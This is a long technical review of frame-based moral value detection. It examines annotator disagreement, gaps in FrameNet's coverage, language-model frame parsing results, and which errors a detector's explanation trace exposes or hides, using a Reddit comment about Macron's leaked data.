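### Missed content or false positives?

The Reddit experiment by De Giorgis and Gangemi points to the opposite problem from the one on Twitter. The detector found a folk value in 91% of items, while annotators found a moral foundation in about a quarter. They see the extra detections as a gain in information about latent moral content, which the few categories of moral foundations theory are too narrow to capture.

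The annotators' labels give some support for this. Of the 716 items without a foundation, the annotators labelled 153 "thin morality", meaning that the item made a moral judgment that fitted none of the foundations. A broader list of values could find something moral in those items. The annotators labelled the other 563 non-moral.

Alternatively, most of the extra detections may be false positives, at least as signs of moral content. The detector found a folk value in 635 of the 716 items without a moral foundation (89%) and in 220 of the 228 items with one (96%). This rough comparison suggests that a detection is weak evidence that an annotator would see a moral foundation in the text. Many of the detections could still correctly identify folk values, since a comment can mention punctuality or fitness without being about morality.

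This check is somewhat unfair to the detector. Each sentence appears once for every person who annotated it, and the detector gives every copy the same result. If one annotator saw a foundation in a sentence and two did not, the same detection counts once in the first group and twice in the second, which narrows the gap between the two percentages. Because of this repetition, the 944 items also provide much less evidence than 944 different sentences would.

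The comment about the theft of Emmanuel Macron's data during a French election gives some support to both readings. Two annotators called it thin morality and one called it non-moral. The detector's labels included betrayal, which looks like real moral content that the annotators had not assigned to a foundation. They also included the folk value "learning", because FRED had misread "course" in a phrase about the course of an election. De Giorgis and Gangemi acknowledge that "learning" is an error, but they do not report how many detections were of each kind. Judges who did not know where the labels came from could estimate this by rating a random sample.

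Separate evidence suggests that annotators miss much of the moral content in posts. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) estimate that the average annotator of the Twitter and Reddit corpora overlooks between 41% and 59% of the texts that express a given foundation. They asked an independent expert to review posts in which language models had found far more moral content than the annotators had, and the expert agreed with the models in most cases. In one such post, the writer asks whether Macron should "dispose of the Algerian dictator". No annotator saw moral language in it, but Claude Sonnet 4 marked care, fairness and authority.

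This makes the latent-content reading more believable in general, but it does not show that a folk-value detector is right to fire on nine items in ten. The expert was judging different programs and saw only posts selected for a large disagreement.

### What a score can show when annotators disagree

People who label these corpora often disagree about whether a text is moral at all. Skorski and Landowska measured agreement on a scale where 0 means two annotators agree half the time, as two coin tosses would, and 1 means they always agree. Agreement on whether a text had any moral content was 0.34 on Twitter and 0.38 on Reddit, so annotators agreed on a little over two-thirds of texts. Agreement on individual foundations was higher, from 0.52 for authority on Twitter to 0.83 for purity on Reddit, but much of this was agreement that a foundation was absent, because most texts lack any given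 foundation.

The way researchers combine these opinions into an answer key can reverse a study's conclusion. In July 2025, Skórski and Landowska found that Claude Sonnet 4 missed 25% to 70% of the texts expressing each foundation on the two corpora, and concluded that language models systematically under-detect moral content. In August they reported that the same model missed 5% to 20% on the same corpora, far less than the human annotators did.

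The July key included a label if even one annotator chose it. The August key came from a statistical model that estimates how reliable each annotator is and then works out the most probable label. If one annotator in four marks a tweet as harm, the July key labels it harm, and a program that matches the other three is counted as missing it. The August method would usually give that one vote little weight. The prompts also differed, so the key may not account for the whole change.

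Asprino and colleagues used a third method, majority vote. A different answer key might also change the frame-based detector's score a lot, in a direction that is hard to predict. Accepting any label with at least one annotator's vote would make some of the detector's false positives correct, but it would also add many labels that the detector could miss.

Ren and colleagues question whether there should be a single answer key. They added a component to BERT that learns each annotator's habits, then asked the model to predict how a particular person would label a tweet. The average F1, which this time includes the easy cases where a foundation is absent, rose from 0.63 to 0.73, with the largest gains for authority and purity. Some of the apparent noise in the labels therefore reflects predictable differences between annotators, such as when one tends to see harm where another sees nothing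 moral. But when the researchers merged the personalised predictions into one label per tweet, the model did worse than ordinary BERT against a key that merged the annotators' labels.

Unlike a frame-based detector, a fine-tuned classifier learns from the same group of annotators who supply the answer key, so it can pick up their habits along with the meaning of the labels. The detector's trigger list follows fixed criteria set by its makers, and a low score against the majority label may partly reflect where they drew the line. Nobody seems to have measured how well such a detector agrees with each annotator separately, so it is unclear how much of its weakness on authority or purity comes from errors in analyzing the text and how much from different criteria for what counts.

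## How much language does FrameNet cover, and can language models fill the gaps?

A frame-based detector can recognise a situation through FrameNet only if the database has an entry for the word that describes it. FrameNet is very large for a hand-written database, but it lacks many words and senses found in ordinary text. Language models can fill some of these gaps. The best models distinguish between situations about as well as people do, and some can use a frame from a written definition, without having seen annotated examples of it. They are less reliable at choosing the label that FrameNet's linguists would choose and at identifying who plays which role, particularly in informal text.

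### The size of the database

FrameNet has 1,224 frames, according to *FrameNet at 25*, a history by members of the project (Boas, Ruppenhofer and Baker, 2024). Words evoke 1,075 of them, and the other 149 exist to connect more specific frames. The database has more than 13,000 lexical units, including about 1,000 multiword expressions. It also has more than 200,000 annotated sentences, according to FrameNet's website. Boas and colleagues give the same figure for annotated instances of frames, though one sentence can contain several instances.

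About a third of FrameNet's annotation covers continuous texts. The rest covers sentences that linguists picked to show the different uses of one lexical unit at a time, so it doesn't reflect how often each sense occurs in ordinary English.

FrameNet aims to cover every word and sense in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts, but it has not yet covered all of the core vocabulary. Boas and colleagues discuss a 2005 complaint by Patrick Hanks and James Pustejovsky about the verb "spoil". FrameNet then had one sense for rotting meat and another for "spoiling for a fight", which together made up less than 3% of the verb's uses in the corpus. It had no entry for spoiling a child or an event. Boas and colleagues answer that the team works frame by frame, so blaming it for missing senses is like blaming a dictionary that has only got as far as "m". That is a fair defence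 of the method, but a program that uses the database today still has to manage without those senses. They may not be added for a long time, because the project has lost funding and staff and its work on English seems to have paused.

### Five kinds of gap

In frame parsing, a target is a word in the text that evokes a frame. Palmer and Sporleder sorted the ways FrameNet release 1.3 can fail to cover a target into five types, starting with the easiest to repair.

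| Gap | Example |
|---|---|
| FrameNet lists the sense but has no annotated examples of it | "Ringer": the database lists both a person who rings bells and a lookalike, but has examples only for the lookalike |
| FrameNet lists the word but has no examples for any of its senses | "Art", as in "the art of change-ringing" |
| FrameNet lists the word, but not in this sense | "Installation": there are entries for a facility and for the act of installing, but none for a work of art |
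| FrameNet does not list the word | "Fabric", whether it means cloth or the fabric of society |
| FrameNet has no frame for the situation | "Ringer" in the game of horseshoes, where it means a throw that encircles the peg |

Annotators can supply missing examples, and a parser that generalises well may not need them. If a sense, word or frame is missing, a linguist has to decide where it belongs before annotators can supply examples.

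Palmer and Sporleder then counted the gaps in three sets of texts. These are their percentages of targets, rounded:

| Text | Right frame, with examples | No examples for this sense | No examples for the word | Sense not listed | Neither word nor frame listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five essays from the *Wall Street Journal* | 43% | 10% | 48% | – | – |
| Twelve reports on weapons programmes | 47% | 8% | 45% | – | – |
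| A Sherlock Holmes story | 52% | 7% | 26% | 3% | 12% |

FrameNet's own team had annotated the essays and reports and added whatever entries those texts needed, so the dashes do not show that its coverage of them was complete. Only the Holmes story was new to the database, and more than 15% of its targets had no entry. Similarly, the organisers of a 2007 parsing competition had to create 40 new frames to annotate three new texts, nearly 15% of all the frames that appeared in them.

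These gaps caused far more errors than the parser itself did. Palmer and Sporleder ran the Shalmaneser parser on the same texts, and it chose the right frame for only 37% to 47% of targets. But their figures imply that when the database had examples of the right frame for that word, the parser was correct 86% to 90% of the time.

### What later releases changed

FrameNet's notes for release 1.3 list 795 frames and 10,195 lexical units, about two-thirds of them with annotated examples. The number of frames has since grown by 54% and the number of lexical units by roughly 30%, so the gaps must be smaller now, but nobody seems to have repeated the five-way count on the current release.

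The closest study, *Out-of-domain FrameNet Semantic Role Labeling* (Hartmann, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2017), used release 1.5 to annotate questions and answers from Yahoo! Answers. Only 2.8% of the targets were words missing from the parser's lexicon, but 30% were pairings of a word and a frame that did not appear in the parser's training data. These percentages are not directly comparable with those for the Holmes story, because the parser was trained on a different part of FrameNet's annotation. The annotators also worked from the existing frames, so the study would have missed some targets that needed a new one.

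Missing entries were also no longer the main problem on this kind of text. Hartmann and colleagues built a parser that was 25.6 percentage points less accurate on the Yahoo text than on text similar to its training data. They attribute only 6.4 of those points to words or word–frame links missing from the lexicon. When the lexicon had the right link, most errors arose because the new texts used familiar words differently. In a medical text, for example, the parser put a 12-minute measurement "window" in a frame for parts of buildings. FrameNet already had the correct frame, so adding entries would not have helped. Correcting spelling also made little difference.

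### How errors compound

Frame parsing has three stages. In "Your contribution to Goodwill will mean more than you may know", the parser must identify "contribution" as a target, choose the frame for giving, and then mark "Your" as the Donor and "to Goodwill" as the Recipient. A mistake at one stage usually causes mistakes at the next, because each frame has its own roles.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a parser finds 95% of targets, chooses the right frame for 90% of those it finds, and then gets each role right 80% of the time. All three rates are assumed, as is the independence of the errors. For a frame with two roles:

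Right frame: 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.86

Right frame and both roles: 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 0.55

Asprino and colleagues' detector checks only which frames are present, so the higher figure applies to it. A rule that distinguished a guard killing a prisoner from a prisoner killing a guard would also need the roles, and it would have both the frame and the roles only about half the time. If the parser chose the right frame for 60% of targets instead of 90%, the two figures would fall to 0.57 and 0.36.

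Hartmann and colleagues measured this effect with SEMAFOR, an older open-source parser. They gave it the targets, so their results leave out errors from the first stage.

| Text | Right frame | Role F1 with the correct frames supplied | Role F1 with SEMAFOR's own frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to its training data | 82% | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 60% | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Tweets | 62% | 0.61 | 0.16 |

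When given the correct frames, SEMAFOR assigned roles as well on web text and tweets as on familiar text, so its difficulty was in choosing the frame. The combined scores are also lower than the product of the scores for the two steps. For Yahoo! Answers, the product is 0.60 × 0.57, or 0.34, but the combined score is 0.19, so the errors are probably not independent. Frames that are hard to identify may also tend to have roles that are hard to fill.

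The figures for tweets matter because Asprino and colleagues tested their detector on tweets. But SEMAFOR's error rates can't be applied directly to the detector, which uses a different parser, FRED, and can also find values through WordNet and DBpedia.

### What language models improve

Language models have slightly raised accuracy at the last stage. Devasier, Mediratta and Li (2025), in *Can LLMs Extract Frame-Semantic Arguments?*, gave models a sentence, its target, the correct frame and that frame's definition, and asked them to fill in the roles. The best fine-tuned model, Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the best earlier parser trained on the same kind of data. Prompting without fine-tuning did much worse. GPT-4o scored 0.59, even with FrameNet's examples in the prompt.

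To test how well these skills carry over to new material, Devasier and colleagues used a fine-tuned version of Phi-4, a smaller model that scored 0.79 overall. When tested on material its training data did not include, it scored 0.71 for new frames but only 0.52 for new roles. Their explanation is that many roles recur across frames, so a model can handle a new frame if most of its roles are familiar, whereas an unfamiliar role is often specific to one kind of situation.

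The result for unseen frames matters for the gaps in FrameNet because a fine-tuned language model can often work from a definition, while a parser like Shalmaneser could not handle a sense that had no annotated examples. However well the model fills roles, it still needs an existing frame, so it can't fill roles for horseshoes if nobody has written a frame for them.

On the Yahoo text, Phi-4 scored 0.53, below the 0.57 that Devasier and colleagues give for SEMAFOR, a much older system. The difference is too small to mean much, and the SEMAFOR score appears to come from the whole Yahoo set, while Phi-4 ran on only part of it. Devasier and colleagues also found that some roles in the Yahoo annotations were not defined in FrameNet, and they often preferred Phi-4's answers to the official ones. They name slang, poor grammar and unfamiliar topics as other likely causes of the low score. Fine-tuning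 on FrameNet's mostly edited texts probably did not prepare the model for informal writing.

They also tried using roles to identify the frame. They prompt the model to fill the roles of each frame that the target could evoke, then pick a frame for which it fills at least one role, choosing at random if several qualify. This method identified the right frame for 86.2% of ambiguous targets, slightly better than the previous best of 85.0%, but its accuracy on all targets was 89.4%, compared with 92.6% for an older method. Chundru, Poddar and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Encode Frame Semantics?*, found that language models can identify frames effectively from a prompt alone, and that fine-tuning substantially improves their accuracy on familiar kinds of text.

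### Two narrower tests

Frames for violence are among the most useful to a moral value detector, and prompted models do well on them. In *Exploring In-Context Learning for Frame-Semantic Parsing*, Garat, Moncecchi and Wonsever (2025) tested models on six of these frames: Abusing, Killing, Rape, Robbery, Shoot_projectiles and Violence. The best model identified targets and their frames with an F1 of 94.3%. For roles, the best score was 77.4% with the correct frames supplied and 74.9% with the model's own frames. The difference is small because the model's frames were nearly always right.

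The task was easier than parsing ordinary text, however. There were only 100 test sentences, all from FrameNet's own examples, and the models had to consider six frames instead of more than a thousand. They also needed examples. In a separate test on the Killing frame, four models scored 30 to 41 F1 points higher when the prompt included annotated sentences as well as the definition.

In that test, the Means and the Instrument of a killing were the hardest parts to extract, with a best F1 of 50% each, compared with 71% for the Killer and 83% for the Victim. A rule about who was harmed would therefore have more accurate information than a rule about who was to blame. Some apparent errors were omissions by FrameNet's annotators. In a sentence about killers who bash a boy over the head with a blunt instrument, one model marked that phrase as the Means, which FrameNet had left unmarked. Garat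 and colleagues consider the model's label correct.

Another test, *FrameBench* (Yano and Sasano, 2026), checks whether a model understands a situation without requiring it to know FrameNet's name for it. Yano and Sasano wrote pairs of sentences that use one verb in two frames. For example, "left the bank after talking with a friend" describes walking out of a building, while "left the bank at the age of sixty" describes giving up a job. The model has to say whether the first sentence, the second, both or neither describes someone quitting.

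GPT-5 got 99.1% of the English questions right, and the human annotators got 96.3%. The human score may be too high, because Yano and Sasano kept only questions that at least two of the three annotators answered correctly. GPT-5 also generated the questions, which might have given it an advantage, but the pattern of results was similar on 100 further questions generated by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

On a separate test where models had to identify the frame itself, GPT-5 scored only 84.0%, and no other model did better. Much of the remaining difficulty therefore seems to lie in matching FrameNet's categories, not in understanding the sentence. The distinctions can be very fine. FrameNet puts "I grazed my knee on the wall" in a frame for bodily injury, but "I grazed the wall with my knee" in one for impact. Asked in which sentence the speaker gets hurt, the largest Qwen and Gemma models that Yano and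 Sasano examined answered "both". Many people might agree, but the answer is wrong by FrameNet's standard. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may score higher.

### Moral vocabulary, slang and other languages

None of these studies measures how much moral vocabulary FrameNet covers. The closest evidence is that De Giorgis found no suitable frame for liberty or betrayal, which suggests that coverage is uneven across values, though this result also depended on his seed words. Coverage would be fairly easy to measure directly by looking up every word of the Moral Foundations Dictionary in FrameNet, then annotating a sample of moral tweets and counting the five kinds of gap. The annotation matters more, because people often describe wrongdoing without using any word found in a moral dictionary.

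FrameNet contains some slang and euphemism. Boas and colleagues mention "dough" for money and "kick the bucket" for dying. A few examples don't show how much slang it covers, and the results for tweets and Yahoo! Answers don't separate slang from other features of informal writing. New terms are a clearer problem, because a word that became common after the project paused is unlikely to be in the database. "Unalive", which people use online as a substitute for "kill", may be one such word. A current language model would very likely understand it, but a pipeline that looks up fixed entries would not connect it to the Killing frame and could miss the harm.

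Other languages, including Japanese, Korean and French, have their own FrameNets, but they can be much smaller. Yano and Sasano needed verbs that evoke at least two frames. The English database had enough suitable pairs of frames for them to sample 800 at random, but the Japanese one had only 335. GPT-5 identified the right frame for 78.3% of the Japanese items, compared with 84.0% of the English ones. On the multiple-choice questions it scored 96.3% in Japanese, again slightly above the human annotators. The size of the database may therefore be a greater obstacle in Japanese than the best models' ability to understand the language. There is no comparable evidence for moral texts in either language.

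### Coarser frames

One remedy is to merge frames that are hard to tell apart, so that each merged frame has more examples and the parser has fewer options to confuse. In *Folding FrameNet*, Ruppenhofer and Pinkal (2011) did this with a program that merges closely related frames and word senses. For instance, the program combined the frames for an arrest, a trial and the notification of charges into a single frame for crime.

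The version that merged the most senses raised the accuracy of frame choice from 93.8% to 96.3% on the affected words. An increase was almost inevitable, since merging left fewer senses to choose from. Accuracy at labelling roles fell from 76.2% to 74.1%.

Ruppenhofer and Pinkal also checked whether the coarser frames were still informative. For pairs of sentences, they measured what share of the second sentence's frames also occurred in the first. With hand-annotated original frames, this share was 11.2 percentage points higher when the second sentence followed logically from the first than when it didn't. With merged frames, the difference shrank to 8.5 points. They still think merging frames is worthwhile if other components handle negation and context, but they advise against merging word senses.

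Two of their examples show what a moral value detector could lose. After the merger, a sentence in which a measure would "cut" unplanned pregnancies shared a frame with one in which such pregnancies "rise". "Executed", in a sentence about people who were put to death, moved from the Killing frame to a much vaguer frame for intentional acts, so a detector that relied on Killing to recognize harm would no longer have that signal.

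### More links and more examples

Another approach is to keep the existing frames and connect more words to them. The same sentence pairs provide some evidence that this could fill much of the gap. When annotators could use a frame for any word that fitted it, even if FrameNet didn't list the word there, existing frames covered 92% of the instances. Only 34% of the instances involved a word that FrameNet both listed under the right frame and illustrated with examples. In these texts, then, the right frame usually existed, but FrameNet often lacked either the link from the word to the frame or examples to learn from.

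Framester's links from WordNet senses to frames address this kind of gap. SEMAFOR also uses WordNet to deal with unfamiliar words, but Hartmann and colleagues did not measure how much this reduces precision. They did test letting their parser ignore FrameNet's word list and choose any frame for any word. The parser could then, in principle, find the right frame for a word that FrameNet had never listed under it. But its accuracy on text similar to its training data fell from 87.6% to 77.5%, because the word list excludes many more wrong frames than right ones.

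Adding more examples for existing entries has brought little improvement. Kabbach (2019), in *Debugging Frame Semantic Role Labeling*, points out that earlier researchers had increased the training data tenfold, using FrameNet's own hand annotation, and gained little. He tried adding automatically generated paraphrases, such as "John handed out an apple to Mary" for "John gave an apple to Mary", but those based on verbs did not improve role identification by a statistically significant amount. He suspects that some of the annotation is redundant, in which case adding similar examples would not improve a parser much.

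### Annotation by language models

Language models could also help write the missing entries. Extending FrameNet to a new subject or language takes a great deal of time because trained linguists have to identify each target and label its roles in context (*Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, 2025). A model could propose the frame and roles for a linguist to accept or correct.

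Letting the model add entries without review would be riskier. If GPT-5's 84.0% in FrameBench carried over to new entries, about one in six would be in the wrong frame. The actual error rate might be higher or lower, since new words are not a random sample of old ones. A wrong entry in the database can affect every later text that uses the word in that sense, while a parser's misreading of a word affects only one sentence. Human annotators also disagree about frames, so the linguist's review would not remove every doubtful entry. In Hartmann and colleagues' study, agreement between annotators, measured as F1, was 0.96 for the Yahoo text, where they had detailed guidelines and a limited selection of targets. It was 0.84 for the tweets, which another team had annotated.

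## Which errors does the trace show, and which does it hide?

A trace is most useful when the pipeline has recorded a wrong step, such as the wrong sense of a word. It helps much less when the pipeline has missed something, because a missed word usually leaves no record. It also can't show whether a link between a situation and a value was a good one. In De Giorgis and Gangemi's Reddit experiment, the pipeline made several kinds of error on one comment, and they published the triggers behind the comment's labels.

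### The Macron comment, node by node

The comment is about the theft of Emmanuel Macron's data during a French election. Its writer concedes that Macron may be flawed and dishonest. But stealing and exposing his data to influence the vote for an outside group is far more dishonest, the writer argues, and more dangerous than voting for him. De Giorgis and Gangemi list these triggers:

| Words in the comment | What the trace records | Value |
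|---|---|---|
| "dishonest" | Candidness frame | Loyalty |
| "national" | WordNet's first sense of the adjective | Loyalty |
| "expose" | VerbNet verb, then a frame for revealing a secret | Betrayal |
| "course" | An incorrect sense of the word | Learning |
| "act of dishonesty" | Law frame | Rigor |
| "dangerous" | WordNet sense and a frame for risky situations | Risk |

FRED correctly matched "dishonest" to Candidness. PreMOn's entry for the frame's *Speaker* role describes someone whose truth or sincerity is "at issue", so the frame covers both honest and dishonest speakers. FrameNet deliberately puts opposites in one frame, as Ruppenhofer and colleagues explain. The error comes at the next step, where ValueNet links the whole frame to loyalty, so an accusation of dishonesty gets the same label as praise for someone's candour.

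Deleting the link from Candidness to loyalty would not correct this comment's loyalty label, because "national" triggers loyalty too. An auditor testing the trace by deletion would have to delete both triggers to remove the label. Deleting the link might also remove a correct loyalty label from "She was always candid with her team". Linking Candidness to betrayal instead would only move the error to candid speakers.

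A better repair would link individual words to values, with "candid" under loyalty and "dishonest" under betrayal, rather than linking the whole frame. The engineer could automate some of this work with FrameNet's tags for positive and negative judgment, but only where linguists have applied them. The engineer would also have to check the word senses that the QUOKKA workflow added because of the frame.

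Other frames probably have the same fault, because FrameNet generally groups opposites together. Kabbach points out that making money and losing it share a frame. An engineer could search for such cases by listing every frame that ValueNet links to only one half of a pair, then checking each one for words of opposite polarity. One bad trace can therefore help an engineer find a class of errors, including some that no reviewer has seen.

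The trigger "national" raises a different problem because it would also fire on a national park or the national average. In this text, FRED seems to have read the word correctly, and loyalty is not an absurd label for a complaint about outsiders interfering in a country's election. A single trace cannot show how often the trigger produces a wrong label. To find out, an engineer would have to collect the texts in which "national" is the only loyalty trigger and check how many deserve the label.

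The error over "course" is the easiest to spot. The comment uses the word for how an election unfolds, but FRED apparently assigned it a teaching-related sense. The lookup then worked as intended, since taking a course is reasonable evidence that someone values learning. Deleting the trigger would remove correct labels from comments about evening classes.

The error should be fixed in the step where FRED chooses a word sense. That step is partly statistical, so retraining it could change how FRED reads unrelated words. The side effects of a hand-written exception for "the course of" would be easier to limit, but the exception must not apply to "the course of study". The trace helps little in choosing between these repairs because it doesn't show why FRED chose that sense.

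The betrayal label is questionable, although it looks right at first. In Moral Foundations Theory, people betray a group they belong to, but the comment accuses people acting for an outside group, who may have owed Macron nothing. The frame records only that someone revealed a secret, so a journalist who exposes bribery would get the same label as a friend who publishes private letters.

An engineer could require evidence of a relationship before the detector assigns betrayal, but the detector would then miss some real betrayals, because many texts don't mention the relationship. Deleting the link would leave the detector few ways to find betrayal, since De Giorgis's published trigger list for it is very short.

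De Giorgis and Gangemi acknowledge that "learning" is an error, but they report "rigor" without comment. The phrase "act of dishonesty" evoked the Law frame, probably because an act can also be a statute. If so, this is the same kind of mistake as the one over "course", and it is just as visible in the trace. Removing the link from Law to rigor would hide the mistake here, but it would also remove the label from texts about strict laws. The risk label has a different fault, which is in the link between the situation and the value. The writer is warning against a danger, but the folk value is a willingness to take risks.

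De Giorgis and Gangemi also treat the loyalty label as legitimate. They argue that the graph explains how one comment can carry both loyalty and betrayal, which would look inconsistent in a plain table. It does explain this, but part of the explanation depends on treating "dishonest" as a sign of loyalty. They were demonstrating the detector, not searching for faults, and this is only one example. Even so, they had the full trace and seem to have overlooked two problems in it.

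None of the labels comes from "steal", although theft is the plainest accusation in the comment. FRED recognised the verb, and Framester marks anyone who steals as socially reprehensible. De Giorgis and Gangemi describe a separate query that can retrieve this judgment and the person it applies to. In this graph, however, the thief is the node for "dishonesty". The comment never names the thieves, so FRED probably gave the role to another noun. This mistake does not affect the value labels, because the detector ignores roles, but a rule that used roles to identify whom a text blames would give the wrong answer.

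### Errors that leave no mark

An auditor might notice that the theft is missing from the Macron trace, because the trace contains other labels to check. When no lookup succeeds, the detector labels the text "non-moral" and leaves the auditor nothing to check. The auditor could then mistake the failed lookups for a finding that the text has no moral content.

About four in ten of the "non-moral" labels in Asprino and colleagues' test were wrong, and an auditor checking the trace for any of those tweets would find no triggers.

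The omissions are also uneven. The detector missed most of the authority labels but found most of the harm labels, so an online community that talked mostly about authority could look much less concerned with morality than one that talked mostly about harm. A researcher could not see this from any single trace.

A text with moral content can end up without triggers for several reasons. The important word may be missing from the databases, which is common with FrameNet, or it may have an entry that ValueNet doesn't link to a value. FRED may leave the word out of the graph, or fail to produce a graph. These faults need different repairs, but they all produce the same label if the pipeline treats a failed parse as an empty result.

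FRED's salience rules can drop an adjective in a subordinate clause. These omissions are especially hard to catch because the graph can be well formed and still lack the trigger. In "We drove home while she, terrified, held the baby", FRED might keep the driving and the holding but drop "terrified". The omission would be even harder to notice if the main clause contained a trigger for another value, because the text would get a label, the trace would explain it correctly, and a reviewer would have little reason to look for a second value.

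Failed parses are easier to count. The 56 Reddit items without a graph probably represent only about 18 sentences, because several people annotated each sentence.

De Giorgis and Gangemi suspect that slang and abbreviations cause some of the failures. If so, failures are more common for people who write informally, and a study comparing groups could mistake a difference in style for a difference in values. Because they report the failures separately, readers can see this problem, which a researcher would hide by labeling the missing results "non-moral".

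The pipeline could expose many of these omissions by saving more information. It could list the words with no node in the graph and the nodes with no link to a value, and use a separate code for a failed parse. A reviewer could then tell a text where the detector found nothing from one it never processed. But the lists would be long, since most words in any text have no moral significance. Reading a random sample of "non-moral" texts would be a more direct check.

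### What the graph records but the lookup ignores

Some information in the graph never affects the label. FRED marks an event as false when the sentence denies it, and also marks events as possible or necessary, but the detector ignores all these marks. In one of Gangemi and colleagues' examples, Rahm Emanuel, then mayor of Chicago, says he won't resign over a police shooting, and the graph marks the resignation as false and necessary. Because the detector ignores such marks, "He lied", "He may have lied" and "He must not lie" could all get the same labels, although the first is an accusation, the second a suspicion and the third a rule.

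An auditor can see this fault in a single trace because FRED attaches the mark to the event, but repairing it is harder. Asprino and colleagues suggest, as future work, treating the denial of a violation as a commitment to the matching value. This would work for "I would never betray my brother", which does express loyalty. But it would also label "The fall did not kill him" as care, even though nobody in the sentence cared for anyone.

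Even recognising what a sentence denies can be difficult. Gangemi and colleagues point out that "she is not unhappy" may not mean that she is happy, so a rule that replaced every negated word with its opposite would overstate the sentence. They also give the example "John is not a doctor, he is a donkey!", where the second half changes the point of the denial, and a rule applied only to the first half would treat an insult as a statement about John's job.

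Other symbolic systems do use negation. *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) describes a system that tests whether one sentence follows from another. It represents each sentence in Abstract Meaning Representation, as a graph whose nodes are concepts or verb senses. Fixed rules then translate the graph into a logical formula, turning conditions into implications and denials into logical negation.

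The translation also lists the basic propositions, without the negation. A value detector that looked up only those propositions would make the same error as the existing one. The error therefore comes from looking up entries one by one, and a rule-based pipeline that used the whole formula could avoid it. Its designers would still have to decide what each kind of denial implies about values.

### What frames leave out

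According to PreMOn's *Compliance* entry, FrameNet's Compliance frame covers acts that "either follow or violate" a set of rules or norms. If a parser assigned this frame to both a kept promise and a broken one, the frame alone would not distinguish them.

"Obey" and "violate" are a documented pair of this kind. PropBank, a database of verb senses and their roles, gives Compliance as the matching frame for both verbs, on its pages *obey* and *Predicate*, respectively. If ValueNet linked Compliance to authority, "The officer obeyed the order" and "The officer violated the order" would both get the authority label, and their traces would differ only in the verb. Adding a link to subversion would give both sentences both labels. These labels might be enough for a researcher to find discussions of rules, but not to tell who followed them.

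Frames preserve some morally relevant distinctions. Ruppenhofer and colleagues explain that FrameNet separates changes that simply happen from changes that someone causes, so "wages fell" and "the company lowered wages" should evoke different frames. "Decapitate" and "shoot" also belong in different frames, because only "decapitate" implies that the victim dies. Frames can include a role for purpose, as when someone sells things to give the money to cancer research. A more sophisticated rule could use cause, outcome and purpose, as long as the writer had stated them.

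Writers often leave out the fact that matters most to a moral judgment, such as what the person intended. "The nurse gave him the wrong dose" could describe an honest mistake or an attempted murder. A correct parse would identify the nurse, the patient and the dose, but not the nurse's intent.

Consent raises the same difficulty. PropBank's notes on "violate" give an example in which John violates the sanctity of Mary's diary, and explain that the sentence depends on an unstated rule against reading other people's diaries. In "John read Mary's diary", no word indicates a violation, and whether there was one depends on whether Mary had agreed. A frame for reading is unlikely to have a role for her permission, so the trace would not show that this information was missing.

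The detector may misclassify irony even when the text contains all the necessary information. Given "What a loyal friend, selling my messages to the papers", FRED could assign the usual sense to "loyal", and the detector would return loyalty. A reviewer would probably notice the error on reading the sentence, but would approve the label if they only checked that each step followed from the last.

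Writers also use moral words without making a moral point. To build *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker and colleagues used a dictionary of about 3,000 words to find German passages that might moralize, meaning that they appeal to a value to support a demand. Only 18% of the passages in the training and development sets moralized. Two of their examples mention child poverty, but one attacks a mayor for ignoring it while promoting prestige projects, and the other neutrally describes a research project. A frame-based detector could find the same trigger in both.

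A neutral passage can still mention a value, so the 18% figure is not an error rate for value detection. It may also be too low, because three experts who re-examined test passages that earlier annotators had marked as neutral found 278 more that moralized. Still, the output of a detector that counted every mention of a value would be a poor measure of how much people moralize.

In the passages that moralized, 47% of the demands were implicit, so annotators had to put them into words. For example, they read a remark that women still earn less than men as a demand for equal pay. The people affected were often implicit too. On average, a passage had 0.65 mentions of people who would benefit from the demand and 0.10 of people who would lose from it. A rule that depended on who gains and who loses would often lack the information it needs, even if the parser made no mistakes.

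Some of the missing information is elsewhere in the text. Kabbach notes that frame parsers usually process one sentence at a time for computational reasons, although the theory behind FrameNet stresses larger units. The second sentence of the Macron comment begins with "That", which refers to the theft and exposure of the data. A parser given only this sentence would find danger and voting, but no crime. Kabbach cites a study in which using the surrounding text improved the identification of roles, so better parsing could repair some of these errors, though it couldn't recover facts that the writer never mentioned.

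### When the rule itself is wrong

Even if FRED parsed a text perfectly and the graph contained every relevant fact, the trace would show only that a rule had produced the label, not whether the rule is right. The link between candour and loyalty is doubtful even for words like "candid", where polarity is not a problem, so correcting the polarity of "dishonest" would not remove the doubt. Telling the truth can help a group or damage it, as when an employee reports her employer's fraud.

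For each folk value in ValueNet, De Giorgis and Gangemi stored the address of the web page where they found it. An auditor could follow the Macron trace from "course" to learning, and from there to a page that lists learning as a value. This identifies the source of the claim but gives no reason to accept it. De Giorgis and Gangemi themselves call values such as fitness and wealth debatable, and ask whether a healthy life should give someone priority for an organ transplant.

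Fixed trigger lists also fit awkwardly with Moral Foundations Theory, because a list must include particular cases, and cultures disagree about them. Most Hindus regard cremation as a religious duty, while Islam forbids it. A list that links cremation to purity would suit many Hindu writers, but many Muslim writers would need a link to degradation. The trace would look equally orderly with either link. Testing on a large corpus might reveal the problem, but only if the annotators included people with different views of cremation.

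Sometimes the theory lacks the right category. Before psychologists added liberty and oppression to the theory, a detector built on it could not have labelled a text as oppression, and its traces would have contained no faulty step. Annotators marked some Reddit items as "thin morality", a label for moral content outside the foundations, which suggests that the current version also has gaps.

An auditor needs evidence from outside the pipeline to find this kind of error, and that evidence has its own faults. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (2022) warns that moral judgments are subjective and prone to bias, and that annotators make mistakes or face ambiguous texts. To train better classifiers, it proposes removing texts that annotators disagree on. Removing these texts could be a mistake when testing a theory of values, because some disagreements about a label may be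 disagreements about the value itself.

Annotators also differ in how sure they are. In the Reddit sample, one annotator was "not confident" about 94 of 157 items, while another said this about 6 of 302. These were the two who chose "thin morality" for the Macron comment. Their agreement is some evidence that the foundations miss something in the comment. But an auditor would want their reasons before changing a rule, and preferably also the views of people from the community whose texts the detector labels.

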